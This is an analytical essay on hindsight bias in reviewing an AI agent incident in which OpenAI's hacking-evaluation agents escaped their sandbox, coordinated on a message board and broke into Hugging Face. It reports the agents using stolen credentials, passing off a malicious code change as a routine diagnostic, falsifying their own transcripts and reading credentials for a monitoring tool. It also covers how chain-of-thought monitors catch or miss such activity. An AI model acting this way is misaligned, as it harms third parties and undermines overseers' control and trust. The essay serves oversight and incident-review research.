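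OpenAI's later account does not fully match any of these versions. The July repairs wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory, so Axios was right about the effect but did not address the intention. Fortune's version credits the July response with a discovery that, according to OpenAI's later account, its leaders had not made. This is a clear case of hindsight contamination. By August, everyone at the talk knew that a board had existed and that OpenAI had wiped it in July, so it was natural to assume the wipe was deliberate.

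WIRED's headline may still be literally true, because the agents planned the attack using a new board they started on 8 July, and no account shows that anyone at OpenAI noticed that board before the break-in. But readers would probably conclude that the company had never noticed any board, which is false. To avoid both errors, a reporter would have had to find out which employees noticed which board and when, and much of that information was not yet public.

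### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but not OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier events in training. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore can't confirm the May observation, the June alert or what leaders knew in July, and the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's word for these.

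On their first visit they received about 80 transcripts, each the trace of a single agent, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Because the selection started from the harm, it was unclear how much relevant activity the search had missed.

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agents behind only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and succeeded with 25% of them. Allowing for agents the search missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

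For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from ExploitGym agents that had interacted with the main board between 7 and 13 July. Combined with the earlier set, which overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues again traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the set holds slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

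The larger set added detail and also changed the earlier account. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurs in the messages, referred to a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They also found that agents had falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests. Their first search for deception had missed these passages.

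The new rule also let the researchers compare the attackers with about 500 agents that did not join the attack, because it selected agents for using the board, whether or not they went on to attack. The resulting set still leaves out nearly all of the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. It can show how agents behaved once they had found one another, but it is a poor guide to what an engineer would have seen in a randomly chosen run.

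### Estimating when agents acted

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when individual actions happened. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't recover the action times within its limits on time and computing power, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. Between two such moments they spread the messages evenly. If messages a and b have known times t(a) and t(b), the estimate for a message k between them is

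t(k) = t(a) + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t(b) − t(a))

Suppose message 0 is timestamped 10:00 and message 30 is timestamped 10:30. The method puts message 15 at 10:15. But if an early command took 20 minutes to run and the other 29 steps together took the remaining ten, message 15 came at about 10:25.

To test the method, the researchers hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, and 99.8% were under five minutes. Roughly 280 estimates were off by five minutes or more, the worst by about nine hours.

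Wijk and colleagues point out that this test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. It gives little evidence of how accurate the method is in long stretches without known times, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

As a separate check, the researchers asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when an agent had learned the time, and the transcript times for these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample for 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the researchers expect some estimates to be off by hours.

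One error was easy to spot because an automated search dated an agent's tampering with its own record to before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was far off, or that the search had misread the action. Errors that don't produce an obvious contradiction would be harder to spot.

The estimates are good enough to show that the attack grew during 11 July, but not to show which of two agents made a discovery first if the times are a minute apart. In one such case, several agents seemed to have developed a technique before the agent that publicised it, and the researchers mention inaccurate times as a possible explanation.

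Several of their approximate times agree closely with OpenAI's table. For instance, they put the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. But the agreement is limited support, because they used OpenAI's data throughout and relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details.

Even perfectly accurate timestamps would show only when agents acted. The researchers also built a database of important messages that records which agents wrote and read each one. This is close to a record of what each agent could have known. No one has published a similar record for OpenAI's staff.

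### AI models as investigators

The three researchers had six days, far too little time to read the transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only parts of them.

The analysis agents made some plain errors. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early version of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expect that others remain.

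Less obviously, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

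This kind of error makes a verdict too lenient, whereas hindsight bias usually makes it too harsh. It also shows a limit to local rationality. The other agents' approval helps explain how the situation looked to the agent, but a reviewer should not accept the agent's own description of the act as correct. The agent may have treated the board's approval as permission, but the board had no authority to give it.

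Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, given that the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds. They saw no specific case of lying but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, by contrast, could see what the attackers did to its systems but had little idea who they were or what they wanted. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the break-in by connecting several signals.

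To work out what had happened, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, which were Anthropic's according to Fortune (2026), but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, and reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether GLM-5.2 made mistakes like those Wijk and colleagues found.

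A fuller timeline followed at the end of July. The accounts of it differ even on the date. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* places it on a Tuesday, which would be 28 July, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a post on a company blog, has 27 July. The timeline contains about 17,600 reconstructed actions, which Hugging Face grouped into 6,280 clusters. noze gives the count for each day:

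| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 28% of the actions fall on the first two days, but OpenAI dates the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Some of the earlier actions must have happened outside Hugging Face's computers, since they included the escape from OpenAI's test environment. The Stack also reports that the agents used an outside company's sandbox. A reader of the daily counts could think that Hugging Face missed nearly 4,000 hostile actions on 9 July, but it may have had no way to see many of them.

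The interpretation of the log changed too. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote of an "agentic attacker" and reported that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". Both phrases suggest someone with a plan to deceive. By the end of the month, the company knew that the agents had been trying to pass a test, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write the fuller timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts, or agents getting in one another's way. A reviewer judging how Hugging Face responded between 13 and 16 July should use the earlier interpretation, even if the later one is closer to the truth.

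## Testing the claim that someone should have known

Critics who argue that OpenAI should have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face are making a stronger claim than that the logs contain warnings. Reviewers of agent incidents often slide between three claims:

- The overseer knew: they were aware of the danger when they decided.
- The overseer could have known: they had some way of finding out.
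- The overseer should have known: a reasonable person in their position would have found out.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as a main takeaway that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. This establishes when the company knew, but not whether it could or should have known sooner.

Saying that someone could have known is a weak accusation, because people can find out almost anything with enough effort. The engineer in the invented 14:05 case might have learned that the storage was shared by opening the agent's trace or by phoning Ana. The company might also have built a better approval screen a month earlier, but the engineer could not have done that at 14:05.

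### Constructive knowledge and foreseeability

Actual knowledge is what a person was aware of, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats them as knowing because a reasonable person in the same position would have discovered it. A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable person in that position would have recognised a real risk of that general kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the exact course of events. The details vary between legal systems.

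*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a leading English case on hindsight. In 1947 two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics at the same hospital on the same day. The hospital stored the anaesthetic in glass ampoules kept in phenol, a disinfectant. The court accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook warned of this danger in 1951, but anaesthetists did not generally know of it in 1947. Lord Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the Court of Appeal found no negligence.

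Denning pointed out that the hospital could have dyed the phenol blue, which would have exposed any leak. The hospital could therefore have known about the contamination, but the court didn't think it should have, because nobody had given the hospital a reason to look for invisible cracks. A hospital that changed nothing after the 1951 warning would not have had that defence.

Courts also limit hindsight by restricting evidence. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from proving negligence with evidence of precautions taken after an accident, though a court may admit that evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility. Some courts decide who was at fault before they hear how bad the injuries were. Judges can warn jurors about hindsight, but a warning made no significant difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment.

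### Five premises

The claim that an overseer should have prevented a harm depends on five premises. A merged record can falsely appear to support each one.

| Premise | What would support it | How a merged record can fake the support |
|---|---|---|
| A signal existed | A record written before the decision, in its original version | A later label carries the time of the run |
| The overseer could see it in time | Arrival times, permissions and a saved copy of the screen | A single time column hides delays, and entries from colleagues' screens look like the overseer's own |
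| The overseer could tell it from noise at a tolerable rate of false alarms | Counts of the same signal in ordinary runs | A search that starts from the harm leaves out the ordinary runs |
| A competent overseer would have acted on it | Procedures in force at the time, and responses to similar alerts before the harm | A summary puts scattered alerts side by side, so that they look like a pattern |
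| The action would have prevented the harm | Tests of the stopping mechanism, and the results of similar actions | A timeline shows only the route that led to the harm, so blocking it seems to be enough |

In the 14:05 case, the "Destructive" label is not evidence that someone should have known, because it did not exist yet. The backup had already failed, but the report had not reached the overseer. The cost alert had reached the overseer, but it may have looked the same as the other 39 alerts. Even an engineer who followed it up might have found only an expensive job and still approved the clean-up ten minutes later.

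All five premises have to be true of the same signal. A reviewer working from a merged log can easily break this rule, usually by accident, by combining the seriousness of one entry with the visibility of another. In the OpenAI case, the staff who handled the plainly visible network alert on 27 June do not appear to have known about the agents' administrator takeover on 26 June, which was plainly serious. A reviewer therefore can't judge their response to the alert as if they had known about the takeover.

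Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. If a reviewer is 80% confident of each of five premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Civil courts often ask only whether each element is more likely than not, rather than whether all of them together are, which makes a claim easier to prove.

### Would OpenAI's present monitor have caught it?

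In both its technical report and the accompanying post, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. The system relies on chain-of-thought monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and its actions and flag signs of misconduct.

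OpenAI had such monitors before the incident. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations the attack came from. The claim is therefore about what a monitor would have seen, and does not show that any overseer had a warning.

The monitor was at least partly built or tuned after the incident. OpenAI writes that it "revised and substantially expanded" its monitoring afterwards. It also acknowledges using "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve the monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it catches, for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. It made these improvements for its reviews of old runs, and neither document makes clear whether the deployed system includes them.

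It is also unclear which event counts as the start of the breach. According to OpenAI's table, a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and first ran an agent's command at 16:07. Agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July. A page more than a day before 16:07 could have come after that discovery, but a page more than a day before 04:38 would have come before it, when responders would have had less reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face.

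Still, the claim is plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, late on 8 July. If a monitor flagged only one in ten of those agents, and its misses were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The monitor's misses might not be independent, because agents running the same model could all word their reasoning in a way that it overlooks. But the agents were often blunt. During the attack, one wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so their report is not an independent check of the claim.

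### False alarms

A monitor that pages staff about every run would also have caught the break-in. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, accounts for false alarms by multiplying the true positive rate (the share of bad cases flagged) by the true negative rate (the share of good cases left alone). A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. OpenAI's claim about July concerns only detection, and neither August document gives a false-alarm rate.

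A monitor can score well and still raise many false alarms. One that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones scores 0.89, but it would raise 200 false alarms over 20,000 good runs.

Warning signs were probably unusually hard to recognize here because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so reasoning about exploits and stolen data is normal. OpenAI reports that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym responses as unsafe. That would have been little help to responders, because they needed to distinguish agents attacking the assigned target from agents attacking something else, and both would have looked dangerous. OpenAI also reports that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Those runs all came from the incident, so they can't show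 how often the system flags actions in harmless runs.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a system with several layers, from probes of a model's internal activations to automated investigation and a human response. It also covers audits of current internal traffic, which are the right place to measure false alarms. The October system may differ from the one behind the August claim.

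### Would a page have stopped the run?

The June response is a reason for doubt. On-call staff saw no need to stop the run even after responders had found the agents' message board, and they might have responded the same way to a page on 9 July about a new one.

OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If OpenAI had put the June alert in that category, the new rule would probably have led to a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The claim about July therefore depends on the new rule as well as the new monitor, but it includes only the monitor.

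There would probably have been enough time. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the test runs. At that speed, a page 24 hours before the breach would have left more than 18 hours to finish stopping them.

Whether stopping the run would have prevented the break-in depends on what OpenAI would have done before restarting it. After the repairs in early July, agents were back on the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming. A pause on 9 July followed by a similar repair might only have delayed the attack, but one that lasted until OpenAI understood the message board would have had a much better chance of preventing it.

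The same problem affects the *Roe* case. Hutter, an anaesthetist who re-examined it in 1990, argued that acidic residue from a steriliser was a more likely cause than phenol. If so, blue dye would not have protected either patient.

### Why tests on known incidents flatter a monitor

OpenAI writes that its monitors were "very effective" in retrospective evaluations but doesn't say which version it tested. Results like this tend to overstate how well a monitor would do on the next incident.

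A monitor tuned on a past incident may flag it early only by luck. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a monitor, each with a 10% chance of flagging the incident early by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The engineers would naturally keep a version that succeeded, and testing it again on the same incident would not show whether it had succeeded by luck.

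Known incidents are also easier to detect than average, because somebody has already detected them. Anthropic eventually found four break-ins by its models, but its first search missed one of them. A test set built after that search would have left out the hardest one to find.

A replay also assumes that the agents do not tamper with the monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. OpenAI found that the agents' attempts to falsify their records had not affected the logs its monitors use, but agents in another incident might succeed.

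A fair test would need at least three things:

- **A monitor frozen beforehand.** The testers fix the model, its instructions, the alert threshold and the definition of a successful alert before they look at the incident.
- **Ordinary runs.** The test includes harmless runs in realistic proportions, and these should involve similar tasks. For ExploitGym, that means agents that tried to hack only what they were told to hack.
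- **Alerts in order of arrival.** The monitor sees each run only up to the current moment, and every alert takes as long to reach staff as it would in practice.

The order of the alarms matters because staff must deal with the false ones that arrive first. If 60 false alarms came before the real one, and a single responder took half an hour to clear each, the real alarm would wait 30 hours, which would use up a one-day lead.

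Which version of the monitoring system to freeze depends on the question. To find out whether OpenAI should have caught the attack, testers would run the monitors it had in early July on the July transcripts. To find out whether OpenAI is safer now, they would run the present system on incidents its engineers have never seen. The August claim confuses the two questions because it relies on a test of the present system against the old incident.

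### When hindsight becomes an excuse

Someone who did see a warning can also claim that it looks important only in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, makes the harshest version of the charge that people saw a warning and didn't act on it. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board on several occasions and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell senior people.

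The published evidence supports only part of that claim. In June, someone decided to let the run continue, or at least advised it. For May, OpenAI records only that a team observed the activity. The team may have reported it to someone, and the report may have gone no further.

The Next Web makes a similar leap when it writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet, though it then attributes the observation to an internal team. Its headline also claims that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI had conceded that the signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in its accompanying post that they should have, but an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

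Even without Mowshowitz's additions, there is a good case against accepting hindsight as an excuse. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests and relied on the sandbox to contain the agents. Containment had already failed when agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to one another and moving through the network, and staff could have seen this without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. If foreseeability requires predicting only the general kind of harm, unauthorised access to somebody else's computers was an obvious candidate, because the agents were trying to hack things.

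The defence also has serious arguments. A network scan is not very surprising during a hacking test, and models often cheat on tests, mostly without harming anyone outside. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Staff who had seen many odd but harmless runs had no example of one that ended in such an attack. If they had stopped every run in which an agent broke a rule, they might have been unable to test their models at all. The later 30-minute rule is also poor evidence that the June advice was careless because, by the reasoning behind Rule 407, learning from an accident does not show that a company was negligent before it.

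For June, the critics seem to have the better argument about escalation. Even if letting the run continue was reasonable, telling the people responsible for containment would have taken very little effort. The advice not to stop the run is harder to judge while the reasons for it remain unpublished.

### The duty to look

Even if nobody at OpenAI had enough information to foresee the attack, critics can argue that this was OpenAI's own fault, because it was not looking. If ignorance were always a defence, a company could protect itself by monitoring less, and constructive knowledge exists partly to prevent that.

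This argument is strong in OpenAI's case because the company already had suitable monitors and used them elsewhere, but did not use them on evaluations in which capable models with reduced safeguards were practising attacks. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. Reuters based this on four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures.

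The June alert also gave responders a specific reason to look further. A closer search of Artifactory might have revealed the previous day's administrator takeover, as one did after the July outage. OpenAI doesn't describe how far the June investigation went.

However, no organisation could meet a duty to read everything, and after an accident it is easy to see where it should have looked. OpenAI's logs show agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, and creating a repository there on 26 May. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed this at the time, and it has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack. Yet when the entries are listed with their event times, they look like a rehearsal for July that the company ignored. The Decoder reports that evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

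A duty to look therefore needs a limit that does not depend on the outcome. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of the loss. Suppose in the invented case that a second engineer could check every clean-up for $200, which would remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing data worth $100,000. The expected saving is $50, so the company can reasonably skip the check. A reviewer who knows about the deletion might feel that the risk was closer to 1 in 200. The expected saving then appears to be $500, and skipping the check looks negligent. Opening the trace would take perhaps $5 of the engineer's time, so it would be worthwhile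 on either estimate if it reliably revealed the danger.

Extending an existing monitor to more runs looks closer to the $5 check, since software does most of the reading. The volume of data is then a better reason to automate monitoring than to skip it. However, false alarms would add to the cost, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much without knowing their rate.

It is also fairer to criticize the choice of which runs to monitor than the on-call advice in June. Managers could make that choice in advance, without having to respond to an alert, and its merits do not depend on what one engineer noticed. On the published evidence, the case that OpenAI as a company should have been looking is stronger than the case that any particular employee ignored a warning. But OpenAI has not explained who left these evaluations unmonitored, or why. Legal action may reveal some of this. The Next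 Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and that 15 states had earlier told it to preserve its documents.

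## Records and review procedures that preserve the view at decision time

Whether OpenAI's staff should have acted in June depends partly on facts missing from the public accounts, such as what the on-call staff had read before they advised letting the run continue. A company can save such facts with little effort at the time. Otherwise, investigators have to piece them together months later from memories and chat messages, and they may not succeed.

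### A minimal record

To judge an approval, a reviewer needs six items. The middle column gives possible entries for the invented 14:05 case.

| Item | Possible entry | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | The backup failed at 13:58 | When it happened |
| Visibility time for each overseer | 14:20 for the engineer on duty, 13:58 for anyone at the backup console | Who could have seen it, and from when |
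| Openings | The engineer first opened the agent's trace at 14:12 | Who called the item up |
| Later judgements, as new entries | "Destructive", written at 14:31 about a run that began at 13:55 | When the judgement came into existence |
| The approval screen as shown | The one-line summary and its two buttons | What the approver had in front of them |
| The agent's context at each consequential step | The text the model received at 14:04 | What the agent could have used |

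The company can store when each record reached each dashboard, queue or search tool, and who had access to those places and when. A record's visibility time for an overseer is then the first moment when the overseer had access to a place that held the record, so the company does not have to store a separate time for every pairing of record and employee.

The rule on later judgements applies bitemporal storage to opinions as well as facts. Under it, the classifier adds its label at 14:31 as a separate entry that points to the run, and leaves the run's entry unchanged. The billing system would likewise add a second entry when it raised the cost alert from "notice" to "critical".

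A screenshot is the simplest way to save the approval screen. The software could also save the layout version and the data that filled it, which takes less space and is easier to search. It should store the exact command that the engineer authorised. If the agent then runs a different command, a reviewer can see that the engineer approved something else.

Saving the model's full input at every step would be wasteful. A company could save it only for steps that delete data, spend money, send information outside the company, change permissions or ask for approval.

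### Logs that nobody can quietly change

After an incident, the people with most to lose may also be able to edit the log. An append-only log accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. An administrator can often get around this, so engineers add a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

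hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute everything after it. To guard against this, the company can deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes. The 14:10 deposit would cover the log as it stood then, with the cost alert and the approval but without the backup report or the label. If anyone later inserted the label above the approval, the log would no longer match the deposit.

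A hash chain preserves the order in which entries reached the log. This order is more useful to a reviewer of the approval than the order of events, but an entry can sit in a log for hours before it appears on a screen. The chain proves that nobody has silently changed the entries since the last deposit, but not that the entries were true, that the software recorded everything, or that anyone looked at them. For example, if the approval software never records refusals, an intact chain will contain none.

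In the July attack, some agents falsified passages in their own transcripts. A chain would expose later changes to a stored entry, but not an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. The scaffold should therefore write the log, using a process the agent cannot alter.

### What flight recorders capture

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds. The voice recording gives investigators evidence of what the crew noticed and how they understood it. An agent's trace is roughly equivalent to the flight data, but agent incidents usually have no equivalent of the voice recording.

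Neither recorder captures what the displays showed, which at Cali depended partly on the pilots' settings. The US National Transportation Safety Board has asked for cockpit image recorders since 2000, and pilots' unions have opposed them on privacy grounds. Saving an approval screen would fill a similar gap and would intrude much less, because it captures the software's output and not the person looking at it.

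Recorders also need to keep data until investigators can retrieve it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time. Congress voted that year to require 25 hours of recording. Even that would be far too short for agents, since Anthropic took about eight months to find its January incident.

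Cockpit voice recordings have unusual legal protection. US law bars the safety board from publishing the audio, and the board releases only the relevant parts of a transcript. A court can order wider disclosure to the parties in a lawsuit only if a judge finds that a fair trial requires it. These limits probably help explain why pilots tolerate a microphone in the cockpit.

### What the law requires in late 2026

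The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires these systems to record "events" automatically (Article 12). Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must retain any logs under their control (Articles 19 and 26).

None of these articles requires a record of when an overseer could see an event. Article 12 comes closest, since it requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, to identify the people who verified the results. The Act normally requires two such people, but the log need not show what either had on screen. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system, interpret its output and stop it. A company would find that hard to prove without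 a record of what its overseers saw, so regulators might eventually ask for one.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Many agents may never be covered. For example, a tool that cleans up a company's storage is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses unless it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

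Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the amended Act does not list it among the postponed provisions. But the Act does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear what a provider would have to report before those rules apply.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can meet it by following a code of practice, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that other methods are allowed. A report under the code must cover several items, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Ezell and colleagues objected, in comments on an earlier draft of the code, that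 the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

The two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require less. Both cover developers of the most advanced models and use the same four headings for a report. CounselStack reproduces the reporting section of SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) contains the matching part of the RAISE Act.

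| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies | A report within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most serious disruptions |
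| EU general-purpose code | Optional; the EU has enforced the underlying duties since August 2026 | A report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same four items within 72 hours |

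None of the five requires a company to record or report what its overseers could see at decision time, but several of their deadlines depend on what somebody knew. In New York, the 72-hour period can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. To enforce this deadline, the state would need to find out who at the company had learned which facts and when.

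Both state laws let a developer file an amended report when it discovers more. If the authorities keep both versions, they will have a record of how the developer's understanding changed. Outsiders will see little of this, because both laws exempt the reports from public records requests and provide only for anonymised annual summaries.

The European rules may also not cover the models involved in the worst cases. As The Next Web points out, the duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributes the July attack mainly to an internal research model that it never released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, including what engineers asked for. Published traces would help outsiders understand the agents, but would reveal little about the people overseeing them without the six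 items above.

### A review in two passes

With a good record, a company can organise the review so that reviewers judge the decision before they learn how it turned out.

1. Someone outside the panel names the decision, the overseer and the time, and runs a query for the decision-time record.
2. Each reviewer reads that record alone. They write down whether they would have approved the request, how likely serious harm seemed, what else they would have checked, and how confident they are.
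3. The panel locks these answers. It then opens the full record and looks for the causes of the harm.
4. Reviewers may change their verdict on the overseer only by adding a dated note that names the new fact. The change counts only if the overseer could have seen that fact by the time of the decision, or v(o, r) ≤ t in the earlier notation.

In the 14:05 case, the first record would contain the approval screen, all 40 alerts, the previous 50 requests and the company's rules as they stood that day. It would list the configuration file separately, as something the engineer might have been able to open. In the second pass, the reviewers would find the label and the backup report, but neither could change the verdict on the engineer. But if they found that Ana had phoned the engineer at 14:04 to warn that the storage was shared, the verdict could change, because the call came before the approval.

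The first step uses a query fixed in advance because whoever prepares the record may know the outcome. Zhu and colleagues found that deleting the diagnosis from hospital notes does not remove all the clues to it. A fixed query gives the preparer less room to select entries or choose words that reveal the outcome.

The two passes may well lead to different conclusions. For example, a panel could find that the engineer's approval was reasonable but that the approval screen was dangerous. The company would then have good reason to fix the screen but no reason to discipline the engineer.

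### Evidence for hiding the outcome

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror et al., 2015) describes a similar procedure for forensic science, called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners study the crime scene evidence and document their findings before they see anything from the suspect. They may revise the findings afterwards, but only within set limits and with a record of the change.

The procedure is meant to prevent mistakes like the one the FBI made after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had reasoned backwards. After seeing Mayfield's print, they began to find features in the blurred print from the scene that were not there.

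Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used that case in a small experiment. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier, and said that these were the wrongly matched prints from Madrid. Four of the five no longer declared a match. Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts the DNA data from a rape case without the case details. The original analysts, who knew the details, had concluded that a suspect could be a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive.

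These studies show that context can sway experts. They are weaker evidence that unmasking in sequence makes verdicts more accurate, because neither compared the full procedure with ordinary practice.

In medicine, Harvey, Fajardo and Innis (1993) examined earlier mammograms from 73 patients later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier images when they did not know the diagnosis, and in 75% when they looked again knowing it. So in about a third of the patients, reviewers who knew the diagnosis could have found a "missed" cancer that the blinded reading did not find. Part of the gap may come from the later images, which showed the radiologists where to look, but an incident reviewer who starts from the deleted volume has the same kind of help.

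The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already lists blinding as one way to keep human annotators from biasing evaluations of AI models. But no one seems to have tested a full two-pass review on agent incidents, so the evidence for it comes from other fields.

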